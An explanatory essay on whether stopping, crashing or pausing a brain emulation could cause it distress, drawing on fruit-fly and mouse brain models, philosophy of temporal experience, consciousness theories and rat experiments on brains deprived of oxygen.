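# Crashes, halts and dying-brain states: could stopping a brain emulation cause distress?

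## What it means to stop an emulation, and why dying brains are the comparison

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular brain's activity closely enough to behave as that brain would. Cision's *Can software suffer?* quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg's description of the method, which is to scan one brain in detail and then write software with essentially the same internal causal structure. Nobody has done this for any mammal. Cruder models of whole insect brains exist, and their builders start and stop them like any other program.

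If a future brain emulation could feel, the way it ends might matter. An operator could stop it between two calculations, the computer could crash, or half of the machine could fail while the other half went on calculating. Some of these endings might put the emulation through a distressing state before it stops, and some ways of stopping it may be kinder than others.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's behavior, while an emulation has to produce that behavior through the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or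 report that it had none. Similarly, a program that only imitates a person could type a plausible last cry of pain without anything like the brain activity that makes a person cry out.

### What the computer calculates

It helps to have an actual model in view. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built one of the fruit fly's brain from its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. For each neuron $i$ their program tracks two numbers. One is the membrane voltage $v_i$, the electrical difference between the inside of the cell and the outside. The other, $g_i$, adds up the input that has lately arrived from other neurons. They change according to

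$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=\frac{g_i-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})}{T},\qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt}=-\frac{g_i}{\tau}.$$

Left alone, the voltage $v_i$ drifts back to a resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$ of −52 millivolts with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds. The input $g_i$ fades faster, with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. When a neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by an amount that depends on how many synapses, or contact points, lead from $j$ to $i$. If $v_i$ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires, and its voltage drops back to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

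A digital computer cannot follow these curves continuously, so it calculates the values one small time step after another. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, ran a fly model of this type on a single reconfigurable chip with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds. Each neuron's state consists of only a voltage, an input, and a counter for the steps left until the neuron can fire again, which together take up 41 bits uncompressed. For 166,700 neurons, that comes to 6.83 million bits, less than a megabyte. The program also has to store spikes in transit, since a signal takes 18 steps to travel from one neuron to the next, but in Ye's design these need at most about 1.3 megabytes more.

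Those numbers and the fixed table of connections make up the model's whole state. Someone could copy them and resume the run on another machine a week later, and the gap would leave no trace in the model.

### Ways a run can end

In a halt, the computer completely stops calculating new states. If the program saved the state first, the halt is a pause, and the run can resume from the saved copy, or checkpoint. Deletion erases that copy, so nobody can resume the run.

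Switching off a computer often both stops a computation and deletes its data, so the two are easy to confuse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg, who used to simulate neural networks, recalls turning off his office computer one evening and realising that he was also deleting a network. He wondered whether he was killing something, and concluded that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was treading on. For a more complex network, the difference between stopping and deleting would matter. Once the computation has stopped, erasing the saved file adds no activity that could be felt, but it removes the chance of running the network again.

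A crash is an unplanned stop. If the whole machine loses power at once, the crash is a halt without a fresh checkpoint. But large models run on many processors, and one may drop out while the rest continue with missing or outdated inputs. In such a degraded run, the emulation keeps computing while parts of it are missing, wrong or cut off.

A degraded run need not look bad from outside. To save memory, Ye tried storing each neuron's voltage and input in shorter fields, which with the counter made 24 bits in all. In software tests the model still ran, but it lost 62.6% of its spikes, and the overall rhythm of its activity bore little or no relation to the original's. Yet it recognised handwritten digits slightly *better* than before, 87.8% of them against 86.9%, because Ye had tuned the format for that task. So an operator who watched only the output would have missed a severe disturbance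 inside. (A cleverer 24-bit format kept the overall activity almost unchanged.)

### What is running in late 2026

Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly's central brain has 127,400 neurons. It performs well for such a simple model. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis fired in every run, but when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 run out of 100. Of 164 predictions they could check against experiments, mostly on living flies, 91% were correct. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls it a genuine whole-brain spiking model, though with highly simplified neurons.

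Others have since run the simulated fly brain on new hardware and given it a body. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted about 140,000 neurons onto 12 brain-inspired chips. Ye's version adds the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, and runs slightly faster than real time. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how Eon Systems coupled the Shiu model to a virtual body, with the two exchanging signals every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly walks to food, stops to groom and eats.

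Such a video supports only limited conclusions. Eon Systems itself says that separately trained controllers move the legs, and that hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The Transmitter reported that, two weeks after the company's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also be trained to drive a fly's body.

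The mouse simulation is far larger and more detailed. The Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, announced it with Japanese partners in November 2025. It models a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and runs on the supercomputer Fugaku. On the website of their simulation program, Neulite, the builders give the count as 9 million neurons. Each neuron is a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, the institute's Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire (2025). A second of brain time takes up to 32 seconds to compute. At that speed, a ten-second shutdown would cover only about a third of a second of the simulated cortex's own time.

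Arkhipov told GeekWire that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate." The cortex model cannot rewire its connections, and it lacks neuromodulators, the chemicals that shift whole circuits between modes such as drowsy and alert. In May 2026 the Allen Institute still described the existing fly and worm models as basic, and cited an estimate of three to eight years for a full emulation of a fly.

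Nobody has shown that the fly models or the mouse simulation feel anything. The builders checked the fly models against taste and grooming, and presented the mouse cortex mainly as a computing achievement. Neither project tested for feeling. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and lists what a wiring map leaves out, including the true strength and delay of each synapse. These omissions are a good reason to think the models are crude, but they don't show that the models feel nothing, and there is no accepted test that could show it.

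### How living neurons keep their charge

A living neuron must use energy continuously to maintain its membrane voltage. Its interior holds more potassium and less sodium than the fluid outside, and both kinds of ion (electrically charged atoms) leak steadily through the membrane. Proteins in the membrane called ion pumps push sodium back out and draw potassium back in. The pumps need fuel, and the brain makes nearly all of that fuel with oxygen and stores very little.

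Excitatory signals move a neuron's voltage towards the point of firing, and inhibitory signals hold it back. A brain needs both, and losing inhibition can increase activity, just as adding excitation can. In the fly model, for example, one group of touch-sensing neurons in the antenna connects directly to a grooming neuron but fails to excite it. When Shiu and colleagues silenced three inhibitory neurons in the model, the same touch signals excited the grooming neuron.

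Doctors usually monitor the brain with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp to record the summed voltage of very many neurons. It cannot pick out single cells, but it shows rhythms when the activity of large groups rises and falls together. Rhythms above about 25 cycles a second are called gamma rhythms. Researchers associate them with attention and perception in people who are awake, but they also occur in deep sleep and under some anaesthetics, so gamma in a recording does not prove that anyone is experiencing anything.

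### Whether to presume that an emulation feels

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat virtual animals. Under this principle, which he described to Gizmodo in similar terms, people should presume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. For example, if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. The principle is a rule for acting without knowing whether software can feel, and Sandberg does not claim to have shown that it can. He told Live Science that he expects neither agreement nor an easy proof, so he would rather be safe than sorry.

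Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a serious reason to doubt that stopping an emulation could cause distress. It holds that consciousness depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of the computer, not on the function it computes. An ordinary processor pushes numbers through the same circuits whether it is emulating a mouse or adding up invoices. On this theory, a perfect emulation of a mouse could behave exactly like the mouse yet feel almost nothing, and how it was halted would make no difference to it. Many neuroscientists reject the theory, but nobody has refuted it.

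The presumption also gets weaker as the model gets cruder, because it depends on the emulation being like the original. A fly model without hunger, arousal or neuromodulators lacks much of what we would expect distress to involve. The presumption is strongest for emulations closer to the original than any that exist today.

### A brain runs down, a program can simply stop

After the heart stops, the brain goes through a period of abnormal activity in which neurons keep signaling to one another with less and less energy. Their ion pumps slow down, ions leak across the membranes, and the cells' voltages become abnormal. In animals, this decline can include a brief burst of fast rhythms called the gamma surge, and it ends in terminal spreading depolarization, a wave in which neurons lose their electrical charge.

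Nothing in the fly model corresponds to this. Its resting voltage is a constant in an equation, and no pump maintains it. Even detailed neuron models usually leave out the processes that supply ions. If the computer loses power, the simulated neurons' voltages do not sag, because they never depended on that electricity as an energy supply and the processor that would calculate the change has stopped too. An emulation would go through something like oxygen loss only if its builders had modelled the pumps and their fuel and then cut off the simulated supply, or if a partial failure of the machine produced a similar pattern.

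So the comparison with dying brains may be a poor one for a clean halt and a much better one for a degraded run. To say when it holds, one needs to know what would make an ending bad. Call any activity between normal running and final silence a terminal state. It is distressing only if three conditions are met:

1. Activity continues after normal running has ended.
2. That activity supports experience.
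3. The experience is unpleasant.

Activity alone is not enough for distress. During a full convulsive seizure the brain is intensely active, but the person is normally unconscious. Experience in an unusual state also doesn't have to be bad. A dreaming brain is largely cut off from its senses, and dreams can be delightful or terrifying. But distress does require some activity, which a clean halt seems to end, whereas a degraded run can sustain it for as long as the machine keeps going.

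Hardly anyone has written directly about whether stopping a brain emulation could cause distress. Sandberg comes closest. He told Live Science that death is usually bad partly because it might involve suffering and partly because it permanently ends experience and identity, and that an emulation restored from a backup would undergo only a "partial death". Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics and consciousness out of their survey, and estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

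Sandberg suggests settling whether software can suffer by building a human emulation and asking it. That would not be enough to learn whether a crash is distressing, because an emulation restored from a checkpoint remembers nothing from after it and could not describe the crash. People whose hearts have stopped and restarted, however, sometimes have experiences to report.

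## Whether an instant stop can contain a last experience

Anything that a survivor of a stopped heart later reports could come from the stretch when the failing brain was still active. A cleanly halted emulation has no such stretch. The computer finishes one state and never calculates another, which suggests a short argument that a clean halt cannot hurt:

1. The computer calculates each state of the emulation from the state before it, together with any input.
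2. After a halt there is no next state.
3. A last experience caused by the halt would need at least one further state.
4. So a clean halt adds no experience.

In symbols, if $s_n$ is the state after step $n$ and $u_n$ is the input at that point, then $s_{n+1}=F(s_n,u_n)$. A run halted after step $N$ consists of $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. Without the halt, the run would have begun with the same states and then continued. An emulation that is in pain at step $N$ stops while in pain, but the halt didn't cause that pain, because the uninterrupted run contains it too.

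The physicist Igor Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, defends a similar principle. Experiences occur at the same time as the activity that produces them, and nothing that happens to the system afterwards can change them. Smashing a brain with a hammer after five minutes of activity makes no difference to what those five minutes were like. Salom applies this to a computer simulation that someone abruptly terminates. But Salom bases the principle on the assumption that classical physics can fully explain consciousness, and adopts that assumption only to attack it. From it, Salom argues that a brain has no more power to produce experience than the act of writing out a very long number, and concludes that the assumption is probably false. Without the assumption, the principle must be judged on its own merits, but it is still very plausible.

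A halt may also catch the computer in the middle of a step, with only some of the neurons updated. A processor works through the neurons in some order, so memory is partly updated during every step of an ordinary run too, and the same comparison works for single changes to memory as for whole steps. The argument holds only if the whole machine stops together. If some processors keep running, they produce further states that the argument doesn't cover.

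A subtler objection is that experience may depend partly on what a machine would have done in other circumstances, as computation does. A device that can only ever display 9 is not multiplying 3 by 3, because multiplying means giving the right answer for other inputs too. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this feature of computation with the common intuition that experience depends only on what does happen. If the intuition is wrong, a machine that is about to lose power might differ in experience from one that will keep running, even though their states match so far. But the machine about to lose power differs only in being unable to produce the next state. If such abilities matter, losing one would more naturally weaken an experience than create a horrible one.

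### How long an experience takes

The third premise seems doubtful if experience takes time. If the shortest possible experience lasts a tenth of a second, it spans a thousand of the 0.1-millisecond steps in Ye's fly model, so nearly every halt would cut an experience off partway.

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a shortest experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) sorts their views into three models. On the cinematic model, the stream of consciousness is a series of stills, like the frames of a film. On the retentional model, each brief episode also represents what has just passed, which is how we hear one note as following another. On the extensional model, the experience itself stretches over time and is made up of shorter experiences.

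Some defenders of the first two models think an experience can have no duration. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, think it has a brief one because neural processes take time. In the same notes, Strawson assumes that experience cannot occur at an instant. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch think each experience lasts about a hundred milliseconds. Neuroscience can't settle the matter yet. Kent and Wittmann, whom the encyclopedia cites, object that most of the leading theories cover only processes shorter than 300 milliseconds and omit the longer periods, up to three seconds or more, over which people experience change.

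The argument doesn't depend on exactly how long an experience takes. Suppose a halt comes 60 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond experience. If the experience needs the full 100 milliseconds, it never occurs. If a shorter version is possible, the emulation has that instead. On the retentional model, the last episode contains the recent past, and on the extensional model, the last stretch of experience is slightly shorter than usual. None of these cases adds a feeling of being cut off.

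The same literature distinguishes hearing a C and then a D as two separate experiences from hearing the C give way to the D, which requires a single awareness that takes in both. Similarly, an experience can end without being an experience of ending. To feel itself stop, the emulation would need a single awareness of both running and having stopped, but it has no states from after the stop.

An instant halt might, in principle, make the last fraction of a second of experience worse than it would have been. The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew attention to experiments in which a later stimulus seems to affect how people perceive an earlier one. If a bang startles an emulation that would recognise a slammed door 200 milliseconds later and relax, a halt after 100 milliseconds prevents the recognition. Normally this wouldn't make the startle any worse, since the longer run contains the same 100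 milliseconds. But if the recognition would have retroactively changed what the bang felt like, the halted emulation has only the unrevised experience. The halt might equally well make the experience better, by preventing a revision that would have made it worse. In either case, it affects only experience that was already under way.

Delays before awareness make it less likely that an emulation would feel distress just before a halt. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) describes a model in which pieces of information compete in pairs up a tree, one level per clock tick, and only the winner at the top becomes conscious. With ten million processors the tree has about 23 levels, so at 100 milliseconds a tick the climb takes about 2.3 seconds. Broadcasting the winner to the rest of the system takes another 0.1 seconds. In such a machine, an alarm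 that one processor raised two seconds before a halt would never reach awareness. The delay depends heavily on the design. If ten pieces compete at each junction instead of two, the climb takes only 0.7 seconds.

### Slow clocks and long pauses

An emulation might think "I left the kettle on", a thought that would take a person one second. If each step simulates 0.1 milliseconds, the thought takes 10,000 steps. The computer might run at a thousandth of normal speed, and the operator might pause it for an hour halfway through the thought.

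| Clock on the wall | What the computer does | Emulated time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00:00 | starts the thought | 0 seconds |
| 0:08:20 | pauses after step 5,000 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1:08:20 | resumes with step 5,001 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1:16:40 | finishes step 10,000 | 1 second |

To notice the pause, the emulation would have to be in a state it would not otherwise have been in, such as one with a memory of a blank. But the computer calculates step 5,001 from step 5,000 in the same way whether or not it pauses between them, so every later state is the same, including everything the emulation could think or report about the pause. The emulation could not notice a slow clock for the same reason. Salom argues that beings in a closed simulation can judge time only against other events in the simulation, so they could not tell how slowly the computer was running.

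Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. They calculate an experience's subjective length by multiplying its wall-clock time by that speed. Here, 1,000 seconds of running at a thousandth of normal speed gives one subjective second, and the hour's pause, at a speed of zero, adds no subjective time.

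This assumes a closed simulation. An emulation with a camera or an internet connection could find out that time had passed. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) makes the general point with the example of a cook whose pan would boil over if someone could pause the cook's brain. An emulation that controlled a robot might likewise restart to find that the robot had fallen. That could be unpleasant, but the unpleasantness would occur in states calculated after the restart, and no such states follow a permanent halt.

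An emulation's inability to notice a pause doesn't prove that it feels nothing during one. Campero and colleagues quote a passage in which one of them, Derek Shiller, asks whether an experience would stretch over 1,000 years if someone paused the computation midway through it for that long. If merely holding the state in memory were enough for experience, an emulation paused while in pain might stay in pain for the whole pause, and it would remember none of it afterwards.

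It would be dreadful if an emulation stopped while in pain stayed in pain, but this is hard to believe, because every backup holding the same numbers would be in pain too. Many accounts also tie experience to change. The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy held that experience is necessarily in flux. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) defends the possibility of conscious simulations, but its definition excludes a static file containing a brain's wiring, because nothing in the file carries out the brain's dynamics.

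If a pause contains no experience, neither does a permanent halt. The two differ only in whether the operator later resumes the emulation, and nothing about the emulation while it is paused depends on that.

The slow clock raises a difficulty for the philosopher Izchak Miller's principle that the content of an experience lasts exactly as long as the act of experiencing it. The principle is close to common sense for someone watching a traffic light change, but in the example, a thought that seems to last one second takes well over an hour. The simplest fix is to measure both durations in emulated time.

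A stricter view, which Campero and colleagues attribute to Ritchie and Klein, is that for some computations correct timing is part of the task. If the brain's computation is one of these, a run at a thousandth of normal speed may not count as the same computation, and it might not feel like anything. That would cast doubt on whether the slow emulation has experiences at any point, but would give no special reason to worry about stopping it.

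### Theories on which the hardware matters

Integrated information theory locates experience in the physical machine, so on this theory the emulated states discussed so far are the wrong things to examine. The theory assigns each system a quantity, $\Phi$ (phi), that measures how far the system's causal structure forms a whole that its parts can't account for separately.

Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three networks of three units each. All three count eight input signals and then give an output, stepping through the same cycle of eight states, but they are wired differently. The first has a high $\Phi$ and the second a lower one. The third splits into two smaller systems, so its $\Phi$ as a whole is zero. On this theory, devices that do the same thing can differ in whether they have any unified experience.

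An ordinary computer is like the third network. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), it would probably divide into many parts with little causal structure. The theory therefore implies that an emulation running on one would feel almost nothing, however it ended.

The theory doesn't rule out consciousness in every machine. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain whose physical causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's would be conscious just as we are. Whether brain-inspired chips like those that Wang and colleagues used for the fly could ever qualify is an open question. If some did, the argument from the missing next state would fail for them in two ways. First, when an operator cuts the power, a chip's voltages take a short time to fall, and the chip meanwhile passes through physical states that no program calculated. Second, a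 chip paused with the power on might go on having an experience, because, as Campero and colleagues note, even inactive elements count towards experience on this theory. Nothing suggests that either condition would be unpleasant, but the argument can't rule that out.

Other theories rule out experience in ordinary computers for different reasons. The physicalist case for simulated minds assumes that computation is sufficient for consciousness. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* gives reasons to doubt this, and Seth suspects that only living systems that have to keep themselves going are conscious. Johnjoe McFadden ties consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field and predicts that AI on conventional computers will never be conscious. If either is right, an emulation on a conventional computer never feels anything, including during a halt.

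Kanai and Ma do not rule out consciousness in a machine just because it runs a simulation. They ask whether the machine physically reproduces the relevant causal organisation, including how it would respond if someone interfered with its parts. Their example has two memory cells, $x$ and $y$. At each step $x$ takes the old value of $y$, while $y$ takes the old value of $x$, flipped if the input is 1. A machine with two physical registers has this organisation, because changing one register alters every later state, but a device that plays back a recording of the outputs does not. They leave open whether an ordinary computer running a brain emulation would have the relevant organisation, and their conclusion holds only if consciousness depends on such organisation.

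Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory outright. They object that it allows a system to have almost any degree of consciousness, whether or not it has the psychological abilities we associate with consciousness. The objection is fair, but it hardly refutes the theory. The dispute affects the question of halting only on specialised hardware, because both positions imply that a clean halt on an ordinary computer contains no last experience.

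### Suffering, fear and the loss of a future

An emulation could have good reason to object to a painless halt. It might dread the halt beforehand, and it might lose a life worth living.

An instant stop doesn't prevent an emulation from fearing the halt beforehand. If it learns at noon that the operator will halt it at one o'clock, it can spend the whole hour in dread. Under Bostrom and Shulman's rule, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience that hour as almost 42 days, while one running at a thousandth of human speed would experience it as 3.6 seconds.

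An operator could avoid the dread by giving no warning, but secrecy raises moral problems of its own. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe Emma, a human brain emulation that a fictional company trains and sells. They count the company's deception as a distinct wrong, even where it causes no pain.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, since death is not present while we exist, and we no longer exist once it is. The argument from the missing next state is close to a computer version of this. It works rather well as an argument about suffering, but loss is harder to assess. The usual reply to Epicurus is that death can be bad without being felt, because it deprives a person of the good things that further life would have held. Bradley and Saad cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel for this deprivation account, and add that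 it implies death could be far worse for Emma than for a typical human, because an emulation might otherwise have lived indefinitely or had access to more of what makes life good.

A pause and a deletion differ enormously on the deprivation account, even if they feel identical. Bostrom and Shulman compare surviving as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, and they think a move from one computer to another can satisfy an interest in survival. They therefore recommend that developers of the most advanced AI systems save a system's full state whenever they terminate it. Ideally developers would save every time step, but they accept that this would probably cost too much. If even the final state is too expensive to keep, they say developers should store enough information to recompute it exactly, including the random seed and the user's keystrokes. They suggest that spending around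 0.1% of the system's budget on storage may be reasonable.

Bostrom and Shulman also propose that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once. If they are right and the emulation can feel, an engineer who reruns the last minute before a halt, to recover the lost state or find a fault, would repeat any suffering in that minute.

Bradley and Saad are less hopeful about backups. In their story the company routinely deletes whole copies of Emma, and they argue that this plausibly destroys many distinct persons. The company can't easily claim self-defence, since many of the copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and it created whatever danger the others posed. Its best excuse would be that it had treated the copies so badly that deletion was the lesser misfortune, but that excuse admits the mistreatment. Saving copies at key points might reduce the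 wrong of destruction, but Bradley and Saad think it would multiply the wrong of creating minds in bad conditions. The company would also have to decide which moments to back up, and somebody would have to keep the files safe indefinitely.

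## Animal experiments on brains that lose their oxygen

Physiologists have recorded how the brains of cats, hens and rats fail without oxygen. These recordings are the closest thing we have to a log of a brain emulation running in a degraded state, but they cover only one kind of fault, in which the energy supply fails everywhere at once.

### The order of events

Charpier's *Between life and death* (2023) traces the first such observation to Richard Caton, who discovered the EEG. In several mammals, Caton found that the electrical currents of the cortex rose considerably after massive bleeding, then dropped to zero once the animal was dead. With the instruments of the time, he could not tell whether the rise was a burst of fast activity or one large, slow wave, but both are now known to occur.

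Researchers usually divide the process into phases based on experiments on cats breathing pure nitrogen. The cats' EEG did not change at first, but within 10 to 20 seconds it shifted to rhythms of 15 to 40 cycles a second, much like those of an aroused animal. Slow oscillations of 1 to 5 cycles a second followed, and then a flat line, which the experimenters called the null phase. If oxygen is not restored, a single large wave, called the terminal spreading depolarization or wave of death, later interrupts the flat line.

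Stéphane Charpier's group at the Paris Brain Institute has timed the whole sequence in rats. In *Laminar organization of neocortical activities during systemic anoxia* (2023), Carton-Leclercq, Carrion-Falgarona and colleagues sedated 42 rats with an opioid, paralysed them and kept them breathing with a ventilator. They then switched the ventilator off for two to three minutes to cut off the oxygen, while electrodes recorded from a patch of cortex that handles touch.

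| Average time after the ventilator stopped | Activity in the cortex |
|---|---|
| First 10 seconds | little change |
| 20 seconds | fast rhythms (15–40 cycles a second) peak |
| 41–45 seconds | slow rhythms (0.5–10 cycles a second) peak |
| 55–57 seconds | EEG goes flat |
| 128 seconds | terminal wave |

Individual runs varied a lot. The EEG went flat after 57 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 23 seconds. The timing also depends on how the brain loses oxygen. In a suffocated rat, the heart keeps beating for a while and the blood still carries some oxygen. Decapitation cuts off the supply at once, and van Rijn, Krijnen and colleagues (2011) found in *Decapitation in Rats* that the EEG then goes flat in only about 17 seconds.

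### What the neurons are doing

Not much changes at first because some oxygen remains. In Carton-Leclercq and colleagues' rats, the blood oxygen level took 13 to 63 seconds to fall below what the monitor could detect.

The fast activity probably starts at the synapses. A neuron signals to the next one by releasing small packets of a chemical transmitter, and a rise in calcium inside the cell triggers the release. In slices of cortex kept short of oxygen, calcium rises early and neurons release packets far more often than usual. The receiving neurons show as many as 300 small currents a second, some excitatory and some inhibitory. These currents continue even when tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve impulses, stops the neurons from firing, which suggests that the lack of oxygen acts directly on transmitter release. Glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, seems to build up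 outside the cells and keep the process going.

Carton-Leclercq and colleagues recorded this phase from inside five neurons with fine glass electrodes. The average firing rate rose from about 9 to about 18 spikes a second and stayed high for around 13 seconds, though the five neurons differed widely. Their voltage barely changed, from −65.7 to −63.2 millivolts, so the ion pumps were evidently still working. Gamma rhythms use almost as much oxygen as epileptic activity, so it is odd that a brain running out of energy produces them. Charpier suspects that failing metabolism is not the whole explanation.

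The slow waves appear as the cells run low on ATP, the molecule that powers the pumps. ATP normally keeps certain potassium channels shut. Without enough of it, the channels open, potassium leaves, and the inside of the neuron becomes more negative, which makes the neuron less likely to fire. In the five neurons, the voltage dropped to −68.2 millivolts and the firing rate to 1.5 spikes a second. Tolbutamide, a drug that blocks these channels, suppresses slow rhythms in brain slices, which is fairly good evidence that the channels help produce them.

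Then the synapses fail. Less calcium enters the nerve endings, some impulses die out before reaching them, and the cells release adenosine, which weakens transmission further. Each neuron stops receiving input and stops firing. But it has not yet lost its charge, and if anything is slightly more negative inside than usual, because its potassium channels are still open.

The fast phase comes from extra transmitter release and begins while the pumps still work. An emulation that treated synapses as simple switches would therefore probably not reproduce it, even if it modelled the pumps and fuel.

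### Two routes to a flat EEG

A large dose of a barbiturate or an anaesthetic gas can also produce a flat EEG that looks much like the one caused by oxygen loss, but the neurons are in a very different state.

Drugs such as pentobarbital silence the cortex through excessive inhibition, which takes 5 to 35 minutes after an injection. The silent neurons remain healthy. Charpier describes an experiment in which researchers gave a rat pentobarbital, waited 30 minutes, and passed a small current into one of its cortical neurons while the EEG was flat. The neuron fired, and its membrane resistance, a measure of how little current leaks out of the cell, had not changed. The cortex can still respond to signals from the senses under such drugs, although it produces no activity of its own.

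Without oxygen, the rat cortex goes electrically silent within about a minute, while its neurons lose energy. After one minute, the neurons' membrane resistance has already fallen because many potassium channels are open. If the oxygen does not return, the neurons will then lose the voltage across their membranes.

A flat EEG therefore shows that spontaneous activity has stopped, or nearly stopped, but not what condition the neurons are in. Some activity can remain in an EEG that counts as flat. Van Rijn and colleagues and the Paris group both counted the EEG as flat once it had fallen to about a tenth of its earlier strength. In a third experiment, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness at Near-Electrocerebral Silence*, found a period of about 13 seconds when the recording looked flat at ordinary clinical settings but still contained some fast activity.

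An operator watching an emulation's spikes would face the same ambiguity. The network could fall silent because of strong simulated inhibition, with its other variables still normal, or because a fault was steadily corrupting those variables.

### The wave, and the way back

The terminal wave begins when ATP has fallen to somewhere between 13 and 18% of its normal level. The pumps can no longer keep up with the leaks, and potassium collects outside the cells. What happens next depends on how a neuron's voltage follows the ratio of potassium outside to potassium inside. At body temperature, potassium stops flowing when the voltage reaches

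$$E_K = 61.5\ \text{mV}\times\log_{10}\frac{[K]_{\text{out}}}{[K]_{\text{in}}}.$$

If the potassium concentration inside the neuron is 140 millimoles per litre, a typical value, $E_K$ is about −103 millivolts with 3 millimoles per litre outside and about −70 with 10. So the leaked potassium raises the neuron's voltage towards the point where its sodium and calcium channels open. Sodium and calcium then rush in and more potassium leaves, which raises the voltage further and repeats the cycle. Pensato, Ospel and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading depolarization*, compare this to a slow chain reaction of short circuits in tightly packed batteries.

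The voltage ends up near −20 millivolts rather than zero because large negatively charged molecules cannot leave the cell. Water follows the ions in, and the neurons swell. They have now lost so much charge that they cannot fire, a state called depolarization block.

In Carton-Leclercq and colleagues' rats, the wave started in one of the two deepest layers of the cortex, 5 or 6, and took about nine seconds to spread through the cortex's full depth. Neurons in layer 5 fire much more than those nearer the surface, which may be why they run out of energy sooner. The group also injected a tiny amount of ouabain, a poison that blocks the sodium–potassium pump, into one layer at a time in rats that were getting plenty of oxygen. A wave of the same shape spread from the injected layer at a similar speed. This is strong evidence that pump failure is enough to start the wave.

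Van Rijn and colleagues, who named the wave, decapitated nine awake rats and eight under anaesthesia. They saw the wave in every rat, after an average of 52 seconds in the awake group and 85 in the anaesthetized group. The anaesthetic may have delayed it by protecting the neurons. The researchers suggested that the wave was the simultaneous death of the brain's neurons, and thought it marked the border between life and death.

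They were right that the neurons lose their charge, but wrong that this kills them immediately. Paris Brain Institute's *Identifying neuronal correlates of dying and resuscitation* (2019) describes an experiment in which Charpier's group restored oxygen to suffocated rats after the wave had begun, while recording from inside single neurons. In about 60% of cases, the neurons slowly regained their charge. The oxygen lets the cells make ATP again, and the ATP restarts the pumps. Many neurons recharge at around the same time, and their combined current appears at the brain's surface as a second, smaller wave, which the group called the wave of resuscitation. Normal firing, synaptic activity and pupil reflexes then returned.

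In the 2023 experiments, the group turned the ventilator back on within 4 to 13 seconds of the terminal wave, and the recovery wave appeared in 46 of 49 runs. It typically appeared deep in the cortex about 18 seconds after the oxygen returned. Surface activity took roughly an hour to regain full strength.

Neurons can recover only for a limited time. According to Pensato and colleagues, they die if the calcium inside them stays high for too long. Recharging also takes a lot of energy, more than normal activity does, so a weak blood supply may not be enough. In one experiment on brain slices, nearly half the neurons in the middle layer of the cortex survived an episode of less than ten minutes without oxygen and glucose, and the proportion fell by about two percentage points with each further minute. Neurons nearer the surface were almost three times as resistant. Nobody has found a sign in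 the EEG that marks the point of no return. Charpier reports that the recordings, up to and including the terminal wave, look the same in rats that later recover and rats that don't.

### Where an experience could fall

The terminal wave is by far the most intense electrical event in the sequence. Pensato and colleagues estimate that the chemical changes during such waves are several orders of magnitude larger than those in an epileptic seizure. One might naturally guess that if any moment of dying is terrible, it is this one.

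The order of events suggests otherwise, because synapses in the cortex have normally been silent for some time when the wave arrives, over a minute in the Paris rats. Pensato and colleagues state that a wave entering such silent tissue will not lead to any perception in the patient. People do notice a similar but harmless wave during a migraine aura, but that wave crosses cortex that still has activity to disturb.

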